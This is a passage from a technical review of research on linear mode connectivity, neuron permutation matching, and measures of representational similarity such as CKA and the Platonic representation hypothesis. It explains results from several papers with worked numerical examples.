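| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, no rotation | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The models are small, with six layers each, and the remaining barrier of 0.41 between the language models is large in practice.

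Learned matching uses the task loss, so the objection to fitted curves could apply to it. But it has much less freedom than a curve with its own full set of weights. A rotation of the image model's 256-number stream has 32,640 adjustable angles, compared with roughly three million weights in the model, and no rotation changes what either original network computes. Most of the match also comes from weight matching, which doesn't use the data. Theus and colleagues found that learning left the orderings from weight matching almost unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation. When they skipped the weight-matching start, a barrier remained after 15 passes through the data.

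*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applied learned matching to much larger models. The method adjusts both networks instead of fitting one to the other. It keeps the orderings of heads and neurons found by weight matching, because learning them is slow in large models. For language models with 160 million weights, the barrier on Wikipedia text was close to zero. The large image model ViT-L kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole line between the two networks. Language models with billions of weights still had small barriers.

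In principle, adjusting both networks should work no better than adjusting one. Applying the same rotation to both networks also rotates their blend, which still computes the same function. Only the difference between the two adjustments therefore matters, and adjusting one network can supply it. Li and Shen nevertheless got lower barriers by adjusting both, which suggests that some barriers in earlier work came from the difficulty of finding a good adjustment.

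### Matching that keeps networks apart

The barrier between two networks can be low even when their neurons are dissimilar. If a layer has enough neurons, the averaged network can run both computations side by side. For example, in a layer of four neurons, network A might use the first two and network B the last two, with all other weights at zero. Averaging the networks halves each one's input and output weights, so the result is a quarter of A's output plus a quarter of B's. In a classifier, the averaged network ranks the possible answers exactly as the average of the two networks' scores would. Its scores are too small, which makes it underconfident, but multiplying them all by a constant corrects this.

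Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, try to bring networks closer to this arrangement by choosing the ordering under which each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other network's signals. Ito and others had found earlier that very wide networks, for instance with 8,192 neurons per hidden layer, come close to this without reordering, provided one corrects the confidence. The new orderings give low barriers in narrower networks.

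They also merged networks by adding their weights, including one trained on handwritten digits and one on clothing, and two classifiers each trained on a different five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Weight matching works poorly in these cases. Networks trained on different classes have not learned the same function, yet the merged network behaves much like the average of the two. Flat loss along the line between two networks after this kind of matching is therefore not evidence that their training runs converged.

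### One ordering per pair or one per network

Sharma and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that reordering neurons removes barriers. Under weak linear connectivity, every pair of networks has some ordering that connects it, though the ordering may differ from pair to pair. Under strong linear connectivity, each network has a single ordering that connects it to all the others. Only the strong version implies that all the networks lie in one basin. The original conjecture implies the strong version under a mild assumption, but nearly all the experiments match two networks at a time and so support only the weak version.

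Sharma and colleagues tested the strong version with three independent networks. They matched A to C and B to C, then measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than when they matched A and B directly. The low correlations between matched neurons may explain this. If a neuron in A and a neuron in B each have a correlation of 0.4 with the same neuron in C, and are otherwise uncorrelated, their correlation with each other is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Sharma and colleagues still think the strong version may hold for very wide networks.

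They have better evidence for an intermediate version, simultaneous weak connectivity, in which a single ordering of the neurons connects each network in one sequence to its counterpart in another. They trained two VGG-16 networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10, found the ordering that matched them at the end, and applied it to the networks saved earlier in training. This ordering kept the barrier between 3 and 8 percentage points of error at every stage of training, compared with about 70 points between the finished networks without reordering. It also worked for networks that they branched off from each run after about five epochs and had not used to find the ordering.

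The most telling result comes from pruning, or deleting weights. A standard procedure repeatedly removes the 20% of weights closest to zero and retrains the network. Which weights survive depends on the run. Sharma and colleagues pruned A this way, used the ordering to map the pattern of surviving weights onto B's neurons, and retrained B with only those weights. B reached its full accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights. The same pattern without reordering failed at every level of pruning. The two runs had therefore come to rely on corresponding connections, which is a more specific similarity than a low barrier.

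Positive results like these count for more than failures do. An ordering that removes the barrier establishes the claim for that pair of networks, however it was found, but a method that finds no such ordering may have missed one. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching often failed on heavily pruned networks, even though the ordering that matched the full networks also worked for their pruned versions. Weight matching also failed on networks from the first 80 or so epochs of training, where the ordering from the end of training works. The researchers therefore don't count a failed search as evidence either way.

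The conjecture is very hard to refute, and Ainsworth and colleagues call doing so essentially impossible for networks of realistic width. Matching methods have repeatedly failed at ordinary widths, which could reasonably lower one's confidence in the conjecture, since the same methods succeed on wide networks. But these failures are weak evidence, and the results for transformers show how far a better method can lower a barrier.

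### Matching at the start of training

Benzing and colleagues report that two fully connected networks lie in the same loss basin, up to a reordering of their neurons, even before training. They trained two networks, each with two layers of 2,048 neurons, and found the ordering that matched them. They then applied that ordering to one network's random starting weights and averaged the result with the other's starting weights. The average of these two untrained networks classified images of clothing well above chance. They could also find such orderings without training the networks, by using the training data and the directions in which an optimizer would move the weights. Neither approach worked for convolutional networks.

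This may be only weak evidence about the starting weights. One such layer can be ordered in 2,048! ways, so the choice of ordering can store up to about 19,600 bits of information, and both methods of choosing it use the training data. Some of the above-chance performance may therefore come from information added by that choice, and little from anything the two random networks had in common.

In larger networks, Sharma and colleagues did not find that orderings computed at the start of training lowered the barriers afterward. This doesn't contradict the result that an ordering computed at the end also works earlier, because the two tests go in opposite directions. Network size may be one reason their result differs from that of Benzing and colleagues. In the copying experiments of Frankle and colleagues, only the small network for handwritten digits reached the same basin from shared starting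 weights. An ordering that suits the start may therefore also suit the end in small networks, but in larger ones it can't account for which basin each run will reach.

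## Why barriers fall in wide networks and what a low barrier shows

Reordering neurons usually leaves a barrier between two image classifiers of normal width, but removes it when the networks are 16 or 32 times wider. One possible reason is that two wide networks contain nearly the same neurons. A low barrier would then be good evidence that the runs had converged. Another possible reason is that wide networks have enough spare capacity for their average to contain both. The barrier would then be low even if the two had learned quite different things. Both effects occur, and which one lowers the barrier depends on the width, the training and the choice of ordering.

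### Two large samples from one distribution

Suppose each neuron has a single weight, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Pairing the neurons of two such networks at random leaves an average gap of 1/3 between partners. If we instead sort both networks' neurons by weight and pair them in order, the average gap falls to about 0.044 with 100 neurons per network and about 0.0044 with 10,000. The two sorted lists are similar only because both are large samples from the same distribution. Averaging two close partners gives a neuron much like both of them, so blending the sorted networks changes little.

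Entezari and colleagues proved that if two networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights are wide enough, some reordering of one network's hidden units very probably leaves almost no barrier between them. Neither network has learned anything, so a low barrier here can't be a sign of shared learning.

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, extended the argument to networks that SGD has trained. Their network has one hidden layer of N neurons, and its output is an average over them:

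f(x) = (1/N) · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

Here wᵢ stands for the incoming weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and σ is the fixed rule that each neuron applies. The argument has four steps:

1. The output is an average over many neurons, so for large N it hardly depends on which random neurons a run started with.
2. Training moves each neuron in response to the network's errors, which depend only on that average. The neurons therefore move almost independently of one another. Each ends up as a nearly independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the data, the starting distribution and the length of training.
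3. Two runs with the same settings draw their neurons from the same distribution, so in wide networks some reordering pairs them closely.
4. Blending close partners gives an output within a small error of the weighted average of the two networks' outputs. With squared-error loss, the barrier can't exceed a small tolerance.

For any tolerance and any chance of failure, the theorem guarantees a width beyond which this works. It assumes that the data and starting weights are bounded, that both runs train for the same length of time, and that the training steps are very small, with a maximum size that depends on the width. It also assumes a bounded σ, which excludes ReLU, though Ferbach and colleagues say a weaker condition would be enough.

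Under these assumptions, independent runs converge to nearly the same function, both on the training data and beyond it, because each network's output is an average over a large sample from the same distribution. The theorem doesn't show that practical networks behave this way, since they are deeper and narrower and train with larger steps.

The required width depends heavily on the number of incoming weights per neuron. With d incoming weights, the gap between partners shrinks roughly like N^(−1/d). An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for random weights in 784 dimensions, halving the gap would take 2^784 times as many neurons. This may be why Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks early in training but could connect the same kind of network later. Ferbach and colleagues argue that training concentrates the weights near a few directions that matter for the task. If the neurons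 varied in only five directions, halving the gap would take 32 times as many. In their MNIST experiments, this effective dimension was correlated with how well the networks connected.

Depth also makes matching harder. A neuron in the second layer has one incoming weight for every neuron in the first, so widening the first layer adds dimensions to the matching problem in the second. Ferbach and colleagues avoid this by sorting the first layer's neurons into a limited number of groups with nearly equal outputs. Only the total weight that a second-layer neuron gives to each group then matters, so the dimension is the number of groups, not the width. But their results for deep networks assume that the neurons in a layer have independent weights. This holds at the start of training, and they leave open whether it still holds afterward.

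Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, avoid the explosion in width by studying a simpler learning problem. "Student" networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons learn to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network of the same type. As the students get wider, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Once the students are wide enough, the barrier shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the width, regardless of the input dimension. Quadrupling the width therefore halves this upper limit. One possible reason for the faster rate is that the students have only a limited set of features to learn from the teacher. Natural images are not labeled by such a teacher, although the researchers report a similar trend on MNIST and with more complex networks.

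### Identical functions with a barrier between them

The results on linear networks in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) do not involve width. In a linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. The simplest example has two layers with one weight each, and its loss is zero when w₁w₂ = 1. The solutions form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. No path of zero loss joins the curves, because a weight would have to pass through 0 on the way.

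With l layers of square matrices and suitable data, the zero-loss solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are. Swapping two neurons moves a solution from one piece to another. If each layer has at least two neurons, reordering neurons can therefore put any two solutions on the same piece, where a curve of zero loss joins them. This result covers only curves, and the loss can be much higher along a straight line.

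The two-unit network for |x| from earlier shows why. Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). Network C has input weights (100, −100) and output weights (0.01, 0.01). Both compute |x| exactly. Their midpoint has input weights (50.5, −50.5) and output weights (0.505, 0.505), so at x = 1 it outputs about 25.5 instead of 1, a squared error of about 600. Swapping C's units barely helps, because the midpoint still outputs about 25.0. No reordering removes the barrier, but multiplying C's input weights by 0.01 and its output weights by 100 does.

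Zhao and colleagues prove that such barriers can be arbitrarily high in any network that applies ReLU or a similar rule before its last layer and can fit its data exactly. Under mild conditions, this remains true after the best reordering of the last hidden layer. A barrier that survives reordering therefore does not prove that two networks compute different functions. The construction needs some very large weights, and limiting weight size also limits the height of the barrier between rescaled copies. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero, so it rarely ends at a network like C.

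Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two good solutions that no reordering connects linearly, which shows that two networks can both fit the data and still lie in different basins, even up to reordering. SGD would not normally find such solutions, so the researchers conclude that linear connectivity comes from training and not from the architecture.

Training settings seem to matter. Ainsworth and colleagues list cases in which their methods fail, including fully connected networks trained on MNIST using SGD with too small a learning rate (the setting that scales each training step) and ones trained using Adam, another optimizer, with too large a rate. They leave open how training favors solutions that connect. Training may steer away from the others, or the others may take up so little of the weight space that a random draw would rarely find them either. The counterexample is consistent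 with both possibilities, so it doesn't count against a volume-weighted version of the random-program picture.

### Two networks inside one

If close partners were the whole explanation for the effect of width, wide networks would connect only in the right order. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of very wide networks and averaged their weights without reordering anything. The averaged networks were almost as accurate as the originals:

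| Network and images | Width | Accuracy lost, no reordering | Accuracy lost, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Each figure is an average over only three pairs of networks, and the results vary widely between pairs, so the figures don't show that matching does harm. Ito and colleagues write in the same paper that matching tends to lower the barrier at every width. The more reliable result is that the order of the neurons stops mattering in wide networks. When they shuffled the neurons of both networks at random before averaging, the wide networks kept high accuracy.

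Their explanation is that the averaged network acts as an ensemble, a system that averages the outputs of several networks. Let a and b be the signals leaving the first layers of networks A and B, and suppose that the first layer of the midpoint network outputs (a + b)/2. Its second layer has the weights (W_A + W_B)/2, so its neurons receive

(W_A + W_B)/2 · (a + b)/2 = (W_A a + W_B b + W_A b + W_B a)/4

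The terms W_A a and W_B b are what each network computes on its own. The other two are interference, where one network's weights act on the other's signals. If both interference terms are zero, the networks have what Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality. The second condition, weak additivity, is that ReLU gives the same result whether it is applied before or after blending the two networks' signals. This holds, for example, if no neuron carries a signal in both networks.

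When both conditions hold, the second layer outputs a quarter of the sum of the two networks' outputs, the third layer an eighth, and so on. At a general point on the line, with weight λ on network A, layer ℓ outputs

λ^ℓ · (A's output at layer ℓ) + (1 − λ)^ℓ · (B's output at layer ℓ)

Ito and colleagues call this layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. They tested it at the midpoint by comparing the direction of the blended network's output with the direction of the two networks' average output. The match was closer in wider networks and almost exact at the last layer.

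The loss has to be corrected for the shrinking signal. In a network with four layers of weights, the midpoint's final scores are (A's + B's)/16, or one eighth of the average of the two. Suppose there are two classes, and in that average the correct one scores 4 points higher than the other. This gap gives the correct class a probability of 98%, and the loss is about 0.02. Dividing the scores by 8 leaves a gap of 0.5, a probability of 62% and a loss of 0.47. Temperature calibration corrects this by rescaling the scores. Ito and colleagues fitted the scaling factor on a fifth of the test images, then measured the loss on the rest. With this correction, the loss barrier was between 0.01 and 0.09 in the widest networks.

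The calibrated network is no longer exactly on the straight line, since rescaling its scores amounts to changing its last layer. Without calibration, a loss barrier remains. The accuracy figures don't depend on calibration.

Two independently trained networks can avoid interfering because each uses only a small part of a wide layer. Ito and colleagues found that most neurons in their widest networks carry almost no signal. If each network used 50 neurons at random positions in a layer, the two would share an average of about five active neurons in a layer of 512 and 0.3 in a layer of 8,192.

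The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in its input that it responds to. A low-rank matrix ignores most directions, so A's weights are likely to ignore B's signals. Earlier work had found that greater width and stronger weight decay both lower the rank relative to the width. When Ito and colleagues cut weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, the averaged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks showed large barriers, and both conditions failed. But they report in an appendix that less weight decay gave smaller barriers in sufficiently wide networks. These results are hard to reconcile, so the role of weight decay is less certain than that of width.

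Robustness to weight changes does not seem to fully explain why barriers fall in wide networks. Ito and colleagues moved a network in a random direction, as far as the distance to its partner. The performance of wide networks hardly dropped, because a change of fixed total size, spread over more weights, alters each one less. But the random move left the hidden signals almost unchanged, while the signals of two independently trained networks differed. Robustness also wouldn't explain why the blended scores need rescaling. Sophia, an optimizer that also uses information about the curvature of the loss, gave better networks but larger barriers, although the team did not retune its settings.

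The ensemble effect doesn't always require extreme width. In their later work on orderings that keep networks apart, Ito and colleagues averaged VGG-11 networks of normal width that each had about 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without reordering, the average had 60.9% accuracy. Weight matching raised this to 80.4%, and an ordering that minimized interference raised it to 87.1%. So even at normal width, an ordering that keeps the networks apart can connect them better than one that makes them similar. (ResNet-20 still needed 16 times its normal width for the midpoint to equal the originals.)

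### Overlap and separation

The blended network behaves differently when matching has made two networks similar. Zhou, Yang and colleagues examined the hidden layers of pairs of networks with no barrier between them in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023). Some pairs were copies that had split from one partly trained network, and others had been trained independently and then matched. In nearly every layer, the blended network's signals pointed in almost the same direction as the weighted average of the two networks' signals. This result was not trivial, because the two networks' own signals differed noticeably. Zhou and colleagues call it layerwise linear feature connectivity.

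They derive it from weak additivity and a condition they call commutativity:

W_A a + W_B b = W_A b + W_B a

Under commutativity, exchanging the two networks' signals leaves the total unchanged, so the two interference terms in the earlier formula have the same sum as the networks' own terms. The second layer of the midpoint network then receives (W_A a + W_B b)/2 instead of a quarter of the sum, so the signal doesn't shrink. Commutativity is equivalent to (W_A − W_B)(a − b) = 0, which holds when the two sets of weights are equal, so making the weights as similar as possible helps. Reciprocal orthogonality can't hold between two identical working networks, because A's weights would have to give zero on A's own signals.

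A pair of networks can therefore be connected for opposite reasons, and simple measurements tell them apart:

| | Similar networks | Networks side by side |
|---|---|---|
| A's weights applied to B's signals | Large response | Almost no response |
| Active neurons | Mostly the same positions | Mostly different positions |
| Size of the blended scores, without normalization | About the same as the originals' | Shrinks with each layer |
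| Random reordering | Brings the barrier back | Makes little difference |

The same two networks can have a low barrier because their active neurons are alike or because of the ensemble effect, depending on how their neurons are paired. Suppose a small share of the neurons in both networks are active and the rest are silent. Matching pairs active neurons with active ones, while random pairing mostly pairs active neurons with silent ones. Both can give a low barrier, but only matching shows that the active neurons are alike. Ito and colleagues found that most of the active neurons in their wide networks overlapped after weight matching, but few did without it. A low barrier from the ensemble effect therefore doesn't rule out a shared distribution of neurons.

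The networks don't have to agree in either column. Zhou and colleagues prove that if linear feature connectivity holds and each network has an error of at most ε, every blend of the two has an error of at most 2ε. When both networks give the right class the highest score, so does any weighted average of their scores, so a blend can be wrong only where at least one of the networks is wrong. Two networks with 5% error could disagree on up to 10% of the test images, and every blend would still be at least 90% accurate. The proof doesn't limit how much the networks differ on inputs that both get wrong or that the test doesn't include.

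### Neurons with fixed roles

Searching for an ordering always raises the question of how much of the connection comes from the search. One way to avoid this is to build the network so that its neurons are not interchangeable, and then average independent runs as they are. Bürgin and colleagues study designs in which the weights a layer uses are

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

Training adjusts W, while F and D are fixed and the same in every run, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For example, setting an entry of D to 0 freezes that weight at the value in F. If each neuron has a different pattern of frozen weights, swapping two neurons no longer preserves the function. Earlier work had found that some designs of this kind give connected runs without matching, but others don't.

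Bürgin and colleagues trace the difference to the data. They define the realization cost of a feature for a neuron as the smallest size of trainable weights with which the neuron can compute that feature on the inputs it actually receives. In a case adapted from one of their examples, the input is (p, εp, q, εq), so the second number is a faint copy of the first and the fourth is a faint copy of the third. Neuron 1's weight on the first number is frozen at 0, and neuron 2's weight on the third is frozen at 0. Both neurons can still respond to p or to q, because each can use the faint copy of the number whose weight is frozen.

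With ε = 0.1, neuron 1 needs a weight of 10 on the faint copy to respond to p, while neuron 2 needs a weight of only about 1. For q, the reverse is true. Assigning p to neuron 2 and q to neuron 1 gives a sum of squared weights of about 2, and the opposite assignment gives 200. Weight decay and gradient descent's own tendency toward small weights both favor the first assignment, so every run is likely to reach it. If the copies are exact (ε = 1), the sums are 1 and 2 respectively, and the random starting weights can more easily determine which assignment a run reaches. The network has no exact symmetry in either case, but with exact copies the neurons are still nearly interchangeable on the data.

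When separate runs of such a network connect without any reordering, the connection can't be an artifact of searching for a good ordering. At moderate widths, where two networks can't easily fit side by side inside one, this is good evidence that the runs put similar features in the same places. The evidence applies only partly to ordinary networks, because all the runs share the fixed numbers in F and D, which steer them toward the same arrangement and may also influence which features they learn. If the runs fail to connect, that isn't good evidence that they learned different features, because the data may have left the neurons interchangeable.

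### What a low barrier supports

At normal width, the strongest evidence for convergence is a low barrier after weight matching, because weight matching doesn't use the data or the loss. Networks with unrelated features would be very unlikely to have such a low barrier. It supports the conclusion that the runs learned related features and arranged them similarly, but not that they compute the same function. For ordinary image classifiers, though, matching usually lowers the barrier without removing it, which suggests only partial overlap.

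Learned matching is harder to interpret because two kinds of ordering lower the loss. It could in principle find one that makes the networks similar or one that keeps them from interfering with each other. This is less of a concern for the small transformers, where learning barely changed the orderings found by weight matching. A researcher could check directly by measuring how strongly one network's weights respond to the other's signals.

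At 16 or 32 times normal width, a low barrier alone is almost no evidence about whether two runs found the same solution, because networks with randomly ordered neurons can have a low barrier too. The more informative measure is how much better matched networks do than shuffled ones. Kiss and colleagues got a small gain by moving wide networks toward their matched partners, but not by moving them toward unmatched ones, which indicates that wide networks share some learned structure.

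Convergence in very wide networks also doesn't imply convergence in narrow ones. The theory of Ferbach and colleagues predicts that runs become more alike as width grows, so runs of a narrower network could still end in quite different places. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that the necessary width depends on how complex the data are, so a language model with thousands of neurons per layer may still be narrow for the text it has to learn.

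## Comparing internal representations and features

When researchers match neurons across independent runs, the matched neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. The two networks may have learned different features, or they may have learned the same features and spread them over their neurons differently. Suppose each of 16 neurons in network A responds to one of 16 unrelated features, while each of 16 neurons in network B responds to an equal mix of all 16, with its own pattern of plus and minus signs. With suitable patterns, a linear formula recovers either layer exactly from the other, yet no neuron in A has a correlation above 0.25 with any neuron in B. Telling these cases apart requires measures that compare whole layers.

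### Neurons with and without a partner

Early evidence on this comes from Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, who trained four copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on ImageNet from different starting weights. All four got between 58.6% and 58.9% of new images right. The team ran two of them on the same images and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the same layer of the other. The share of neurons with at least one partner above 0.5 fell steeply after the first layers:

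| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a partner above 0.5 | 83% | 63% | 37% | 8% | 25% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since a partner that just meets it explains only a quarter of a neuron's variance. But every layer also had some neurons with near-perfect counterparts. The results were similar with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

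Correlation between single neurons misses features that several neurons share, as in the 16-neuron example. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 were enough in the second. They suggest that one network might use six neurons for human faces and another five, so one-to-one matching would pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting had failed.

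### Centered kernel alignment

The most common measure for whole layers is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Instead of pairing neurons, it compares which inputs each network treats as similar:

1. Run both networks on the same n inputs. Put A's activations in a table X, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and B's in a table Y. Subtract each column's average from it.
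2. For each network, score the similarity of every pair of inputs by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding the products. This gives two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
3. Treat each n × n table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

For the linear version, this works out as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores the order of the neurons, any rotation of a layer's activations and any overall change of scale, so networks A and B in the 16-neuron example get a CKA of exactly 1.

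Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis ignore more differences between layers. They treat two layers as identical if any invertible linear transformation turns one into the other, even one that stretches some directions enormously and shrinks others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because it then gives the same score to every layer whose activations are linearly independent across the inputs. They also trained ten image classifiers with the same design from different starting weights and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another network, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the measures based on canonical correlation between 1.4% and 15.1%. In transformers, though, all the measures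 did reasonably well.

So independent runs build up their representations through the same stages in the same order. The test shows only that corresponding layers are closer to each other than to their neighbors, not how close they are. But the CKA between runs approached 1 as the networks got wider, which fits the theory that wide networks draw their neurons from a shared distribution.

A high CKA can hide a real difference between networks because strong signals dominate the score. Suppose networks A and B have two neurons each. The first neuron carries the same feature in both, at ten times the strength of the second. The second neuron responds to one feature in A and to an unrelated one in B. The CKA is 0.9999, even though half of the features differ. If the weak feature decides the answer on some unusual inputs, the networks will disagree there. In real classifiers, Kornblith and colleagues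 found that the part two networks shared in their last hidden layer of 64 neurons had only about ten dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10 has classes. Much of the agreement in that layer may therefore be what any network needs to choose the right class.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as training a linear layer to connect the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible up to that linear layer. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places and kept good performance, though early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Later work stitched together networks with different training objectives,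 and Merullo and colleagues connected an image model to a language model with a single linear layer.

Stitching can make two networks look more similar than they are, because the connecting layer is trained on the task. Suppose the class of an image can be computed linearly from the activations in A's layer. The connecting layer could then pass B the activations that B typically has for that class, and B's last layers would give the right answer even if A had recognized a sheep by its wool and B by its outline. Good performance therefore shows that A's layer contains the information B's last layers need, but not that the two networks represent images alike. Stitching can also miss similarity if the relationship between the layers isn't linear or the connecting layer trains poorly.

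Moschella and colleagues joined models without a trained connecting layer, so the objection about that layer doesn't apply to their result. They described each text by its similarity to other texts instead of by its raw activations, and found that the first half of a model trained in one language worked with the second half of a model trained in another.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

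Huh and colleagues draw on results like these to hypothesize that networks with different designs, objectives and kinds of data are all converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the reality that produces them.

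Their main measure is the share of nearest neighbors that two models have in common. For each input, they list the ten inputs closest to it in each model's representation and compute the share that appears on both lists. They compared 78 image models this way and sorted them by how many other visual tasks each could do well. The more capable models were more similar to one another than the weaker ones were.

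"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared image models with language models by giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Better models of either kind had internal representations more similar to those of the other kind. The language models whose representations were more similar to those of one image model, DINOv2, also did better on tests of common sense and grade-school mathematics.

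But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbors. With about a thousand pictures, unrelated models would share about 0.1 of ten neighbors in a given pair of layers. The agreement is therefore far above chance but still very incomplete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave fewer options. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Third, networks favor simple solutions, and this bias grows with network size. A volume-weighted random draw is also biased toward simple functions, so convergence due to simplicity bias wouldn't count against the volume-weighted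 version of the random-program picture.

For one type of training they also give a mathematical argument. Contrastive learning trains a model to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. Under some conditions, the best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. The right-hand side depends only on how often things occur together. If pictures and words both recorded the same events with nothing lost, it would be the same for both, and so would the similarities between inputs. Real captions lose a great deal, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions did raise the agreement. They concede that no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also point out that models may look alike partly because researchers share preferences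 and hardware, and that specialized systems may not converge at all.

### Similarity that arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from the similarity measures. Larger models have wider layers, and CKA rises with width even when the layers have nothing in common. If two layers of d neurons contain independent random noise, their CKA on n inputs is about d/(d + n). With 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. When there are many more neurons than inputs, each input resembles only itself in both networks, so both similarity tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and they look alike.

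A second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be larger by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both. They shuffle the inputs of one model so that its activations no longer match the other's input for input, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and set a threshold at the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. They change scores below the threshold to 0 and rescale the rest so that perfect similarity remains 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

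They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The linear CKA between the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 afterward. For the nearest-neighbor measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

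As Gröger and colleagues say, this weakens the original hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Models can have the same neighbors without having the same overall geometry, although models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbors.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbor measure is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models agreed significantly on this measure too, and more capable models agreed more.

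However, their new measure is less global than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and with 1,024 inputs these links make up at least half of the tree. This may partly explain why the two measures had a correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by how closely the two models agreed on its length. Under a moderately strict rule, in which a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, both measures kept between 35% and 39% of their original value. Any such rule would lower the scores, so it is more informative that the advantage of capable models also shrank as the rule got stricter, on both the local and the global measure. So there is now good evidence that image and text models converge on which things belong together, but only weak evidence that they converge on exact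 distances.

Philosophers' objections concern the word "reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to the supposed endpoint, because it is a probability distribution over events in the world and not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't settle what a representation is about. An activation that correlates with sheep in the data may correlate equally well with "sheep or woolly blanket", and these measures don't distinguish the two. This matters for prediction because two models can agree on every available picture of a sheep and still disagree on a picture of a blanket.

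### Translating between text embeddings

A stronger test of shared geometry is to translate between two models' embeddings without any matching pairs to learn from. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator, vec2vec, on a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets came from different texts, so the translator never saw the same text embedded by both models.

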